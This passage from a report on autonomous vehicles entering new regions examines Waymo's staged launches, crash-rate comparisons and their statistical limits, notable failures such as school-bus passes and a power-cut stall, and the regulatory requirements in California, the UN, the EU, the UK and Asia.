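| Darkness | Real | Synthetic | Untested | Synthetic | Untested | Untested |
| Sensor faults or new sensors | Real | Untested | Synthetic | Synthetic | Untested | Untested |
| New city as a whole | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real map only |
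| Signs, signals and right of way | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Behaviour of local drivers | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

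## What has happened when driverless services entered new regions?

From its first day in a city, a driverless taxi service must handle unfamiliar signs, traffic rules and local driving habits all at once. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest public record of operating under these conditions. It began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

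In August 2026, Waymo's published figures covered more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March. In *From the road* (2026), Waymo estimated that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over that distance than human drivers would have had. A September update raised the mileage to 271.3 million and the estimated reduction to 95%. Both sets of figures come from the company, but they draw on crash reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires every operator to file.

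### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo opens a new city in stages:

1. People drive the cars around to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signs.
2. The software drives, with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
3. The specialist leaves, and employees ride as passengers.
4. Waymo gradually admits members of the public from a list of people who have signed up.
5. Anyone with the app can order a ride.

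The last two stages took about six months in Dallas and Houston. Waymo opened both cities to people on its list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. By then it had served nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. In San Diego and Tampa, the same stages took six weeks. Waymo began admitting the public there on 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and opened both cities to everyone on 14 October.

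The company also repeats some stages when something other than the city changes. In Dallas, it planned separate driverless tests on freeways before taking passengers there. When it moved its software to a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put specialists back behind the wheel. This precaution is sensible because some detectors performed badly with new camera positions.

### Crash rates by city

Waymo publishes crash rates for the five areas where it has driven the most. It compares them with human crash rates based on police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rates toward the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. All the rates below are per million miles and include crashes regardless of fault.

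| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
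| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected at the human crash rate. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74% overall and 49% in Los Angeles.

Empty cars are a harder problem, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has no occupants to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that 66% of crashes injured someone for human-driven vehicles, compared with 28% in a set of 167 driverless crashes. The share was 44% among the driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They can't account for all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less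 frequent.

The average human driver is also fairly easy to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, made a second comparison with human-driven cars of recent models. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

The most recent peer-reviewed crash comparison that Waymo cites is from 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo researchers co-wrote it. A newer and more independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but not those in which a passenger only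 complained of pain and walked away.

Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% qualified for analysis. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

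Judging crashes from written reports also has a weakness, because the operators write the reports. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the narratives in the federal reports. Among crashes where the form listed a police agency, the model labelled 46% not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the police. Human readers could miss some crashes in the same way, but Teoh and colleagues would have had to miss about two-thirds of the qualifying Waymo crashes for Waymo's true rate to match human drivers' rate.

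In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS count includes crashes that only damaged property, the two figures cover different years, and Waymo weights the human crash rate by neighbourhood, which changes that rate. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributes to the gap, so "90% safer in San Francisco" would be a poor summary of the evidence.

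### What the first miles can show

In September 2025, Waymo (2025) listed no reported crashes of any kind in Atlanta. It did not compare itself with human drivers, saying it had driven too few miles there. That caution was justified, because the rate in the table above works out to seven injury crashes by June 2026.

A short calculation gives the highest crash rate that a clean record can reasonably hide. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is:

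P(no crashes) = exp(−r × n)

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound, ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record over n miles would have less than a 5% chance.

Atlanta's human drivers have 6.44 injury crashes per million miles, so a new fleet would need to drive about 0.47 million miles (3/6.44) without an injury crash to show that it does better. Human drivers have only 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the fleet would need 13.6 million miles without one to show the same for those crashes.

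Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash, which Waymo reports on its website as a 100% reduction. The 95% upper bound on its serious-injury crash rate is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

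For each kind of crash, the next table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without one to bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to the human rate.

| Area | Injury crash | Serious-injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.4 million miles | 8 million miles |
| Atlanta | 0.5 million miles | 14 million miles |
| Austin | 0.9 million miles | 18 million miles |
| Los Angeles | 1.2 million miles | 20 million miles |
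| Phoenix | 1.5 million miles | 30 million miles |

Where human drivers crash less often, a driverless fleet needs more miles to show that it is safer than they are. In Austin and Los Angeles, fleets have driven enough miles without a serious-injury crash to show a rate below the human one. Phoenix and San Francisco have had such crashes, so the 3/n rule, which requires zero events, doesn't apply there, but their rates are still far below the human ones.

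Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a service would have to drive about 250 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven only slightly more than that in all five areas combined, and it says this is too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

A single serious-injury crash would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a fleet in Atlanta would need about 22 million miles instead of 14 million. Waymo began limited service in Austin in 2024 and had driven roughly 11 million miles there by the end of 2025, still short of both totals.

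Early results can also be misleadingly bad. Austin's 4% increase in the IIHS study comes from its first months of service, and Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. There were too few early crashes to tell whether the increase was bad luck or the cars really drove worse at first.

Raw crash counts are even less useful when a fleet is growing. Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times, while the company reported fewer crashes per mile.

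### When can results from other cities be pooled?

An operator that can't wait for 14 million local miles will want to count the miles it has driven elsewhere. Waymo's figures give some support for this. Its injury-crash rate varies little across five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, although the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five areas, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in five.

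The percentage reductions vary much more between areas than Waymo's crash rates do. They range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, too wide a range for chance to explain. The two measures also give different forecasts for a new city. If human drivers there have 2 injury crashes per million miles, applying the average reduction of 82% gives a predicted Waymo rate of 0.36. Using Waymo's average rate gives 0.67, almost twice as many crashes. Waymo's average rate fits the five areas better, although companies usually advertise percentage reductions.

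We can only guess why the rate is so steady. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Much of the remaining risk therefore depends on how other people drive, and the rate could rise in a city where drivers leave shorter gaps, even if the software stayed the same.

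Pooling data across cities works less well for minor crashes. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Jang used all 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026 to predict crashes in each of four cities from data on the other three. A single shared rate predicted badly, especially in Phoenix, and models that allowed each city its own rate did much better.

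Part of the difference between the cities' results probably comes from the mileage estimates. Jang knew the total distance for those months but not each city's share, so allocated it in proportion to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. That assigns too many miles to Phoenix, the oldest market, and too few to Austin. The last column below instead uses each city's share of the miles added in the first half of 2026, which is also an approximation.

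| City | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles, Jang | With recent mileage shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

Austin goes from clearly the worst city to an ordinary one. The four rates still differ by more than chance would produce, but the highest is now about 1.5 times the lowest, down from 3.5 times.

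Insurers have a compromise between ignoring other cities and treating them all alike, called credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average of all cities

Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises as experience in the city accumulates. Jang's value for Austin was 0.115, so the estimate for Austin was 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles. Most of that estimate comes from the other cities.

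For a city with no driverless miles, Jang's model relies most on data from cities with similar street layouts, populations and past crashes. Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix, while Boston and Miami resemble San Francisco. The resulting ranges are very wide, from 0.2 to 3.9 reported crashes per million miles in Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 in Miami. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to show whether relying on similar cities works better than a simpler method.

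The central forecasts also look too low. They are all close to 1 crash per million miles, although no city in the data had fewer than 2.9. The fitted model multiplies the crash rate by about six for the software version that most of the cars were running, and the forecasts appear to leave that factor out. The wide ranges reasonably reflect the uncertainty about new cities, but an insurer shouldn't use the central values.

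Pooling is easiest to defend when the cars, software and definition of a crash are the same, the existing cities have similar results, and the new city has nothing important that the existing ones lack. Another warm American city with wide streets might qualify. Denver doesn't qualify for winter driving, because Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* that Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, is meant to cope better with snowy roads, but the crash figures to June 2026 can't confirm that it does.

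### School buses and dark traffic lights

Crash rates also leave out failures that hurt nobody. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. By early December, the Austin school district had counted about 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo issued a software recall in December.

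Conditions specific to Austin probably did not cause the fault, since the rule on passing school buses is much the same across the country and the same fault appeared in two cities. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could count violations that might go unnoticed elsewhere. An operator could have driven millions of miles in a city without such cameras and learned nothing about the problem from its crash reports.

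On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large area, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended the service. This incident had even less to do with entering a new region, because Waymo had served the city since 2022. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of requests had delayed the answers. It said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

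That failure still matters for new regions. Remote staff can help one car, but an unfamiliar situation may overwhelm them if the whole fleet needs help at once. A local festival, a flood or an unusual road closure in a new city could cause this. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem.

### Tesla in China

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Its record can't be compared with a driverless fleet's because the human prevents many crashes. The system is still informative about geographic shift, since Tesla sells it over wide areas rather than opening one city at a time.

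When Tesla released city driving features in China in February 2025, drivers soon reported that the car used bus lanes and ran red lights. Elon Musk had said a month earlier that Tesla could not take its Chinese video out of the country for training and was using publicly available videos of Chinese streets. The new region seems to be part of the cause, at least for the bus-lane errors, because bus-lane markings and hours are local. American drivers have reported red-light violations too. All of these reports from China are anecdotes, with no count of how often the system handled the same situations correctly.

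### London, Tokyo and other foreign cities

Waymo's published crash rates come entirely from American cities, where traffic keeps to the right. London, where traffic keeps to the left, would be a much larger change than another American city. *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (Chivers, 2026) reported in February that service there could start as soon as September. On 20 October, Waymo said it still aimed to launch there before the end of the year, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026).

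Waymo took its first cars to Tokyo in 2025 and aims to carry paying passengers there in 2027, starting with a small fleet and growing to about 100 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*). The date depends on official approval and on Waymo finishing its own validation. Cars in Tokyo drive on the left, and the streets are much narrower than those in American cities.

Waymo has also announced plans for Singapore, where planners trained on Boston data did badly in research tests. A good result there would not contradict those tests, because Waymo will have had time to gather local data before it carries passengers.

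Chinese operators have also moved abroad. WeRide began driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. In September 2026, WeRide and Uber received Spain's first national permits for testing autonomous vehicles, and they expected to start commercial service in Madrid by the end of the year. These launches show that companies can take a service to another country, but not how safely it drives there. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and IIHS notes that even in the United States, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

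### Why a successful launch is not zero-shot transfer

Before Waymo opens to the public in a new city, it maps the streets, drives them for months with specialists on board and has the chance to correct whatever goes wrong. A low crash rate after launch is evidence that the whole process works, but it can't show how the software would have driven on its first day, which is what a test of zero-shot transfer measures.

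Operators also choose where their cars drive. Waymo built most of its record in places with little or no snow, and its crash comparison covers only surface streets. Within a city, demand may instead draw the cars to more dangerous areas, because people want rides in busy districts where human drivers crash more often. The weighting by neighbourhood corrects for some of this, but not for the time of day or for kinds of weather in which the fleet has never driven.

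Remote assistance also makes crash rates harder to interpret. If a car safely passes an odd roadblock after a remote worker confirms that it may, the trip still adds to the driverless mileage, and published crash rates don't separate such cases from those the car handled without help. If an operator enters a difficult city and its staff answer twice as many requests for help, the crash rate could stay the same even though the model performs much worse on its own.

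Waymo also keeps changing its software, and it combines the miles from all releases. Phoenix's total includes miles driven with much older software, while the miles in a newer market such as Atlanta come only from recent releases. A newer city could therefore look as safe as Phoenix because better software made up for harder streets.

None of these crash comparisons includes the software's scores on synthetic corruptions or in simulation before each launch. Waymo may well have run such tests, and they may have predicted its results accurately. But a low crash rate in Austin is not evidence that the tests were accurate, because the months of supervised driving could have caught the faults they missed.

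## What do regulators now require before a vehicle may operate in a new region?

Before Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Diego, it needed approvals from two California agencies, and its cars had to comply with federal safety standards. Only one of these three requirements concerned how the cars would drive in San Diego.

| Body | What it controls | Evidence about the new area |
|---|---|---|
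| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Safety standards for vehicles, and exemptions from them | None |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Whether a company may deploy a given vehicle in a given area | Test miles in the area and an updated safety case |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Whether a company may charge for driverless rides | Procedures for protecting passengers |

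### The federal role and the lighter states

NHTSA does not license driverless services city by city. Under federal law, a manufacturer may sell a vehicle for use on public roads once it certifies that the vehicle meets NHTSA's standards or obtains an exemption from them, as *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00* explains. The standards are the same nationwide, so a certificate valid in Phoenix is also valid in Boston. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox began paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026 after NHTSA granted an exemption for its purpose-built vehicle, the Los Angeles Times reported.

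NHTSA deals with driving faults mostly after they appear, through investigations and recalls like the one over school buses. A recall covers the affected cars in every city. In California, the DMV may also immediately suspend a company's permit for those cars while a recall of the driving system is open.

States decide where driverless cars may operate, and many have lighter rules than California. Carrier Atlas' *California DMV Publishes Final AV Regs for Heavy-Duty Trucks* describes California as more prescriptive than at least 26 other states and reports that truck developers tested in Texas. Lighter rules leave more of the launch decision to the company but don't necessarily mean less testing. Waymo opened Dallas and Houston in stages, as it does elsewhere.

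### What California requires for a new area

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately, and the agency planned to phase in others over the following months (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's deployment rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list the changes a company can make only after getting its permit amended. The table compares that list with some of the changes that caused trouble in research tests.

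| Change | On the DMV's list? |
|---|---|
| New geographic area | Yes |
| New type of road | Yes |
| Top speed raised by more than 15 mph | Yes |
| Different days or hours of operation | Yes |
| Lifting a restriction named in the permit, such as snow or fog | Yes |
| New make or model of vehicle | Yes |
| New sensors on an approved model | No |
| Retrained driving software | No |

The last two rows show a gap in the rules. The DMV can still request information about such changes, but nothing on the list requires a company to wait for approval before making them. Moving a camera by 20 or 30 centimetres was enough to distort a detector's distance estimates in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and a retrained network may drive differently in every city at once.

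To add an area, a company must describe an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. It has to cover five subjects:

- functional safety, or what happens when a part or program fails
- safety of the intended function, or hazards that arise although nothing has failed
- artificial intelligence safety, which the DMV describes as risks unique to machine learning
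- cybersecurity
- operational safety

Distribution shift belongs mainly under the second and third. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian in unfamiliar light, an inspection of the hardware would find nothing wrong.

The company describes how its evidence supports the case but does not have to submit all of it. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The agency also says that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks companies to state which standards and methods they used rather than prescribing one.

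That reasoning is sensible because no single benchmark predicts driving well, but it lets applicants choose their own evidence. A company could include corruption tests, closed-loop simulation and results from a geographic split, or leave out all three. The DMV may ask for more information or consult outside experts, so how much evidence a company must provide probably depends on who reviews its application.

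The data behind an updated safety case may come from "on-road testing or virtual simulation". The provision sets no separate test of whether the simulator is realistic, and requires only that each of the five subjects follow relevant standards and best practices.

The company must also drive at least 25,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain", so simulation can't replace road testing altogether. A safety driver may be on board for all of those miles. For a company's first permit in the state, the minimum is 50,000 miles.

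Several further requirements concern local conditions more directly:

- The company certifies that its software is designed to obey the state's traffic law and the local ordinances of the area.
- It lists the conditions in which the cars cannot drive reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or construction zones, and describes how they will react to them.
- It certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved area.
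- It sends local authorities a written notice with the start date, the hours of operation and a list of every public road the cars will use.

The first of these certificates covers local rules, the kind of change that research has tested least. None of the tests of fixes for geographic shift measured signs, signals and right of way separately, and NAVSIM's original score does not measure whether a car obeys traffic lights. A company therefore has to rely on its own tests when it certifies that its cars will obey local rules.

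### What can 25,000 miles show?

A small fleet can meet the mileage requirement quickly. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day each would finish in five days.

A distance of 25,000 miles is far too short to compare crash rates. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without an injury crash rules out only rates above 120 per million miles, about 18 times the rate for human drivers in San Francisco. A fleet with the same injury crash rate as those drivers would complete the distance without an injury crash about 85% of the time.

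If a car misreads a local road marking once every 8,300 miles on average, there is a 95% chance that the error will occur at least once during the test, but the chance falls to about 10% if the error happens once every 250,000 miles. The requirement therefore works best for finding common problems with the new streets, provided the company notices and records them.

The result also depends on where the company drives. The cars must cover the intended domain, but the rule sets no minimum for each district, road type or weather condition. A company that spread 25,000 miles evenly over 18 counties would drive about 1,400 miles in each. It could also do most of its driving in the easiest counties and make a few trips through the rest, though it is unclear whether the DMV would accept that as driving "throughout" the area.

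Heavy trucks have a higher minimum, but miles driven elsewhere can count toward it. To add an area, a truck developer needs 250,000 miles, and up to 200,000 of them may come from other jurisdictions if the company supplies the same reports on them that California requires. Its trucks must cover at least 50,000 driverless miles in the intended domain in California. The rules also let truck companies submit a summary of out-of-state testing in a domain that is "the same or comparable".

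The mileage rule for cars has no such allowance. A robotaxi company with a hundred million miles in Phoenix needs the same 25,000 local test miles as one with none. That seems right for geographic shift, since no amount of driving in Phoenix shows whether the software can handle a San Diego trolley crossing. The allowance for trucks may be justified because motorways vary less between states than city streets do, but the regulation does not define "comparable", and a developer could argue that almost any motorway qualifies.

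### Which failures reach the regulator?

California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automation switched off during a test, including when the test driver took over as a precaution. The DMV dropped this report because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if a system failure prompted it, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

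The old figures were hard to compare because a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. But the new definition may miss the failures most typical of a new region. If the software confidently mistakes an unfamiliar bus lane for an ordinary one and the test driver steers out of it, every component has still worked as designed, so a company could reasonably decide that there was no malfunction to report. Another company might count the same event as a degradation, and their figures would not be comparable either.

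The DMV does receive reports of hard braking, collisions and vehicle immobilisations (cases in which a driverless car gets stuck), along with the miles driven. These reports would reveal a car that brakes sharply at every unfamiliar sign, but not one that makes a mistake without braking hard, crashing or getting stuck.

If problems appear after approval, the DMV can now restrict a permit, whereas before it could only suspend the permit or leave it alone. It may reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, exclude some kinds of weather, or require a person in the vehicle. It can therefore treat one difficult district differently from the rest of a permit area. The company can have the restriction lifted by supplying data on how it fixed the problem.

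### Waymo's 18 counties

Waymo's largest expansion in California shows how the two state approvals relate to each other. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for that expansion and the three earlier applications.

| Area | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
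| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

The DMV approved the last expansion five months before it adopted its new rules, so the 25,000-mile minimum and the updated safety case did not apply. Under the older rules, the DMV asked for a summary of the company's testing in the intended domain, covering the miles driven, the test methods, and any collisions that caused injury or more than $1,000 of damage.

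The approval covered both a new area and a new vehicle, which researchers would want to test separately. If the Ojai does worse in Sacramento than the older Jaguar does in San Francisco, the difference could come from the car, the city or both. The rules don't prevent a company from applying for both changes at once.

After the DMV's decision, Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry paying passengers. The commission's staff reviewed Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan. Such a plan covers how passengers find the right car and reach a support agent, what happens if a hostile person approaches, and how the service works for people with disabilities, but not how well the car drives.

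San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi advisory committee objected, while 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether driverless services come to their streets.

The CPUC's staff rejected the objections as outside their authority. They wrote that local control is a broader policy question for the commission's rulemaking, and that whether the cars can operate safely on public roads is a matter for the DMV. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November, a month before the power cut, so it could not have considered that incident, which is the best public evidence of how a whole fleet might fail in an unusual situation. That evidence was largely outside the scope of the CPUC's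 approval.

On 1 May the staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. Two weeks later Waymo described its incident teams, its measures to limit disruption and its messages to riders. The staff found this "responsive", meaning that it answered the question, but the approval includes no test of whether the measures would work in San Diego.

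The April rules give local emergency officials a new power to order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Officials can use this power only in emergencies, so a city can't use it to keep a service out.

The approval allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties before it had finished testing in all of them. On the day of the approval, a company spokesperson said that Waymo was preparing to launch in San Diego and "continuing to validate its technology in Sacramento", according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo was already allowed to charge for driverless rides in Sacramento but held back because of its own safety process. A less careful company with the same permissions could have launched sooner.

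### The United Nations method

Many countries outside the United States use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. A 1958 UN agreement lets countries recognise each other's approvals, and a new regulation will extend this recognition to automated driving systems. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

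The regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation will be considered adopted and will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International had predicted that it would enter into force "in around a month".

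Even then, approval under the regulation will not allow a driverless car onto any particular street. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation creates a common framework within which each country issues its own approvals. For countries with other regulatory systems, such as the United States, the forum prepared a parallel text called a global technical regulation. Both texts cover systems that do all of the driving within a defined ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

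The two texts share what regulators call a multi-pillar method. No single test decides the outcome, and the manufacturer combines several kinds of evidence in a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a summary of the global technical regulation, lists the main parts. The example of a car that has to give way to trams in an unfamiliar city, which is invented, shows what each part could contribute:

1. Audit. Assessors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, its organised process for finding and controlling risks. They might ask how the company learns about local tram rules and who checks that the software follows them.
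2. Simulation. The manufacturer runs thousands of tram encounters with different speeds, gaps and weather, including ones too dangerous to stage.
3. Track tests. A real car meets a dummy tram, so the real sensors and brakes are part of the test.
4. Road tests. The car drives among real trams and local drivers, who may behave in ways that nobody thought to simulate.
5. In-service monitoring. After launch, the manufacturer reports serious events, and a series of near misses with trams could lead the authority to act.

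Simulation, road tests and the audit each cover a weakness of another. Road tests show how the vehicle behaves in real traffic, but they rarely include events such as a tram running a red light. Simulation can include these events, though it may model them inaccurately. The audit examines how the company searches for problems, so it matters most for those the company has not yet encountered.

The method has few fixed pass marks. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*.

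Robustness research offers some support for keeping the required tests flexible. Developers can train for a fixed test, and in experiments by Mintun and colleagues, part of the gain from training on altered images disappeared when the corruptions changed. A regulation with a fixed list of fog and snow filters would risk the same result. With flexible requirements, however, two authorities may judge similar evidence differently, and a manufacturer might prefer to apply to the more lenient one.

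Mutual recognition makes it more important which authority approves a vehicle. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise also apply to authorities that only accept an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore accept an approval from an authority that has never dealt with its roads, even if it lacks the expertise to assess the vehicle's safety case itself. Its main opportunity to examine local conditions would then be when it decides where the vehicle may operate.

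It is also unclear when a new city would count as a change under the UN method, because the evidence has to cover the vehicle's ODD and a new city may fit the existing description. California avoids this problem by requiring an amended permit for any new geographic area, even if no other condition changes.

### When does a simulation count as evidence?

Regulators call a simulator credible if it is good enough for the manufacturer's purpose, so the same simulator may be credible for one use and not for another. For example, a simulator that accurately reproduces braking distances on dry asphalt may be adequate for testing emergency stops in Phoenix, but it would provide little evidence about the same stops on wet cobblestones.

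A June 2026 proposal to amend the global technical regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that produce the simulated drive) and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that UN experts are drafting guidance that covers frameworks for assessing credibility.

For example, a manufacturer using the neural renderer that Lindström and colleagues tested would have to list night scenes and heavy rain as weaknesses of the renderer. An authority in a rainy city would then know that the simulated results did not cover much of the local weather.

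A list of limitations is less useful for assessing errors in conditions the simulation is declared to cover. Before further training, detectors scored much lower on rendered images than on real ones, even for ordinary daytime streets, which the renderer was supposed to handle. To judge such errors, an authority needs a measured comparison between simulated and real drives and some idea of how large a difference it will accept. The proposed paragraph, as summarised, requires the manufacturer to identify limitations but sets no maximum error.

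It also matters where the manufacturer compared its simulator with real driving. A simulator checked only against drives in Munich may match Munich's streets and traffic well but Tokyo's poorly. Documenting the scope of the comparison would at least make this limitation visible.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets uniform procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Authorities use it to approve a type of system rather than a service in a particular city, so companies also deal with national authorities. WeRide and Uber, for example, obtained Spanish permits to test in Madrid.

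In January 2026, approvals for driverless services in the United Kingdom still depended on when the government implemented the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Hürriyet Daily News reported. The government said vehicles would have to pass "rigorous" tests showing they are at least as safe, competent and careful as human drivers. It planned pilot schemes for later that year. Waymo already had dozens of cars in London with safety drivers, gathering data and mapping the streets.

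The British standard sounds more demanding than California's, which requires the DMV to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". How demanding it is in practice depends on which human drivers the government compares the cars with and how it measures those drivers' safety. Human injury-crash rates vary more than threefold across the American areas where Waymo drives, so a car could be safer than the national average and still more dangerous than the drivers in a town with a low crash rate.

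A company also can't use crash records to prove that it meets the standard before it launches. Comparing serious-injury crashes in San Francisco requires 8 million miles of driving, and even that would take 50 cars more than four years at 100 miles a day each. Safety drivers would also prevent some of the crashes that the test is meant to count. Approval will have to depend on other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and driving errors that don't cause a crash.

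China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft global technical regulation. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the Chinese version contains additional and more detailed provisions. More detail could mean more fixed tests, which would make results easier to compare between companies but would also be easier to train for. Japan co-chaired the group that drafted the UN texts, and its representative expects them to help automated driving develop safely.

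### Scores, splits and fresh validation

We found no requirement for a synthetic robustness score or a test on a geographic split in California's rules for adding an area, or in published accounts of the UN, EU and UK rules. Companies may use either as evidence, and some probably do, but none of these sources gives a minimum score for either.

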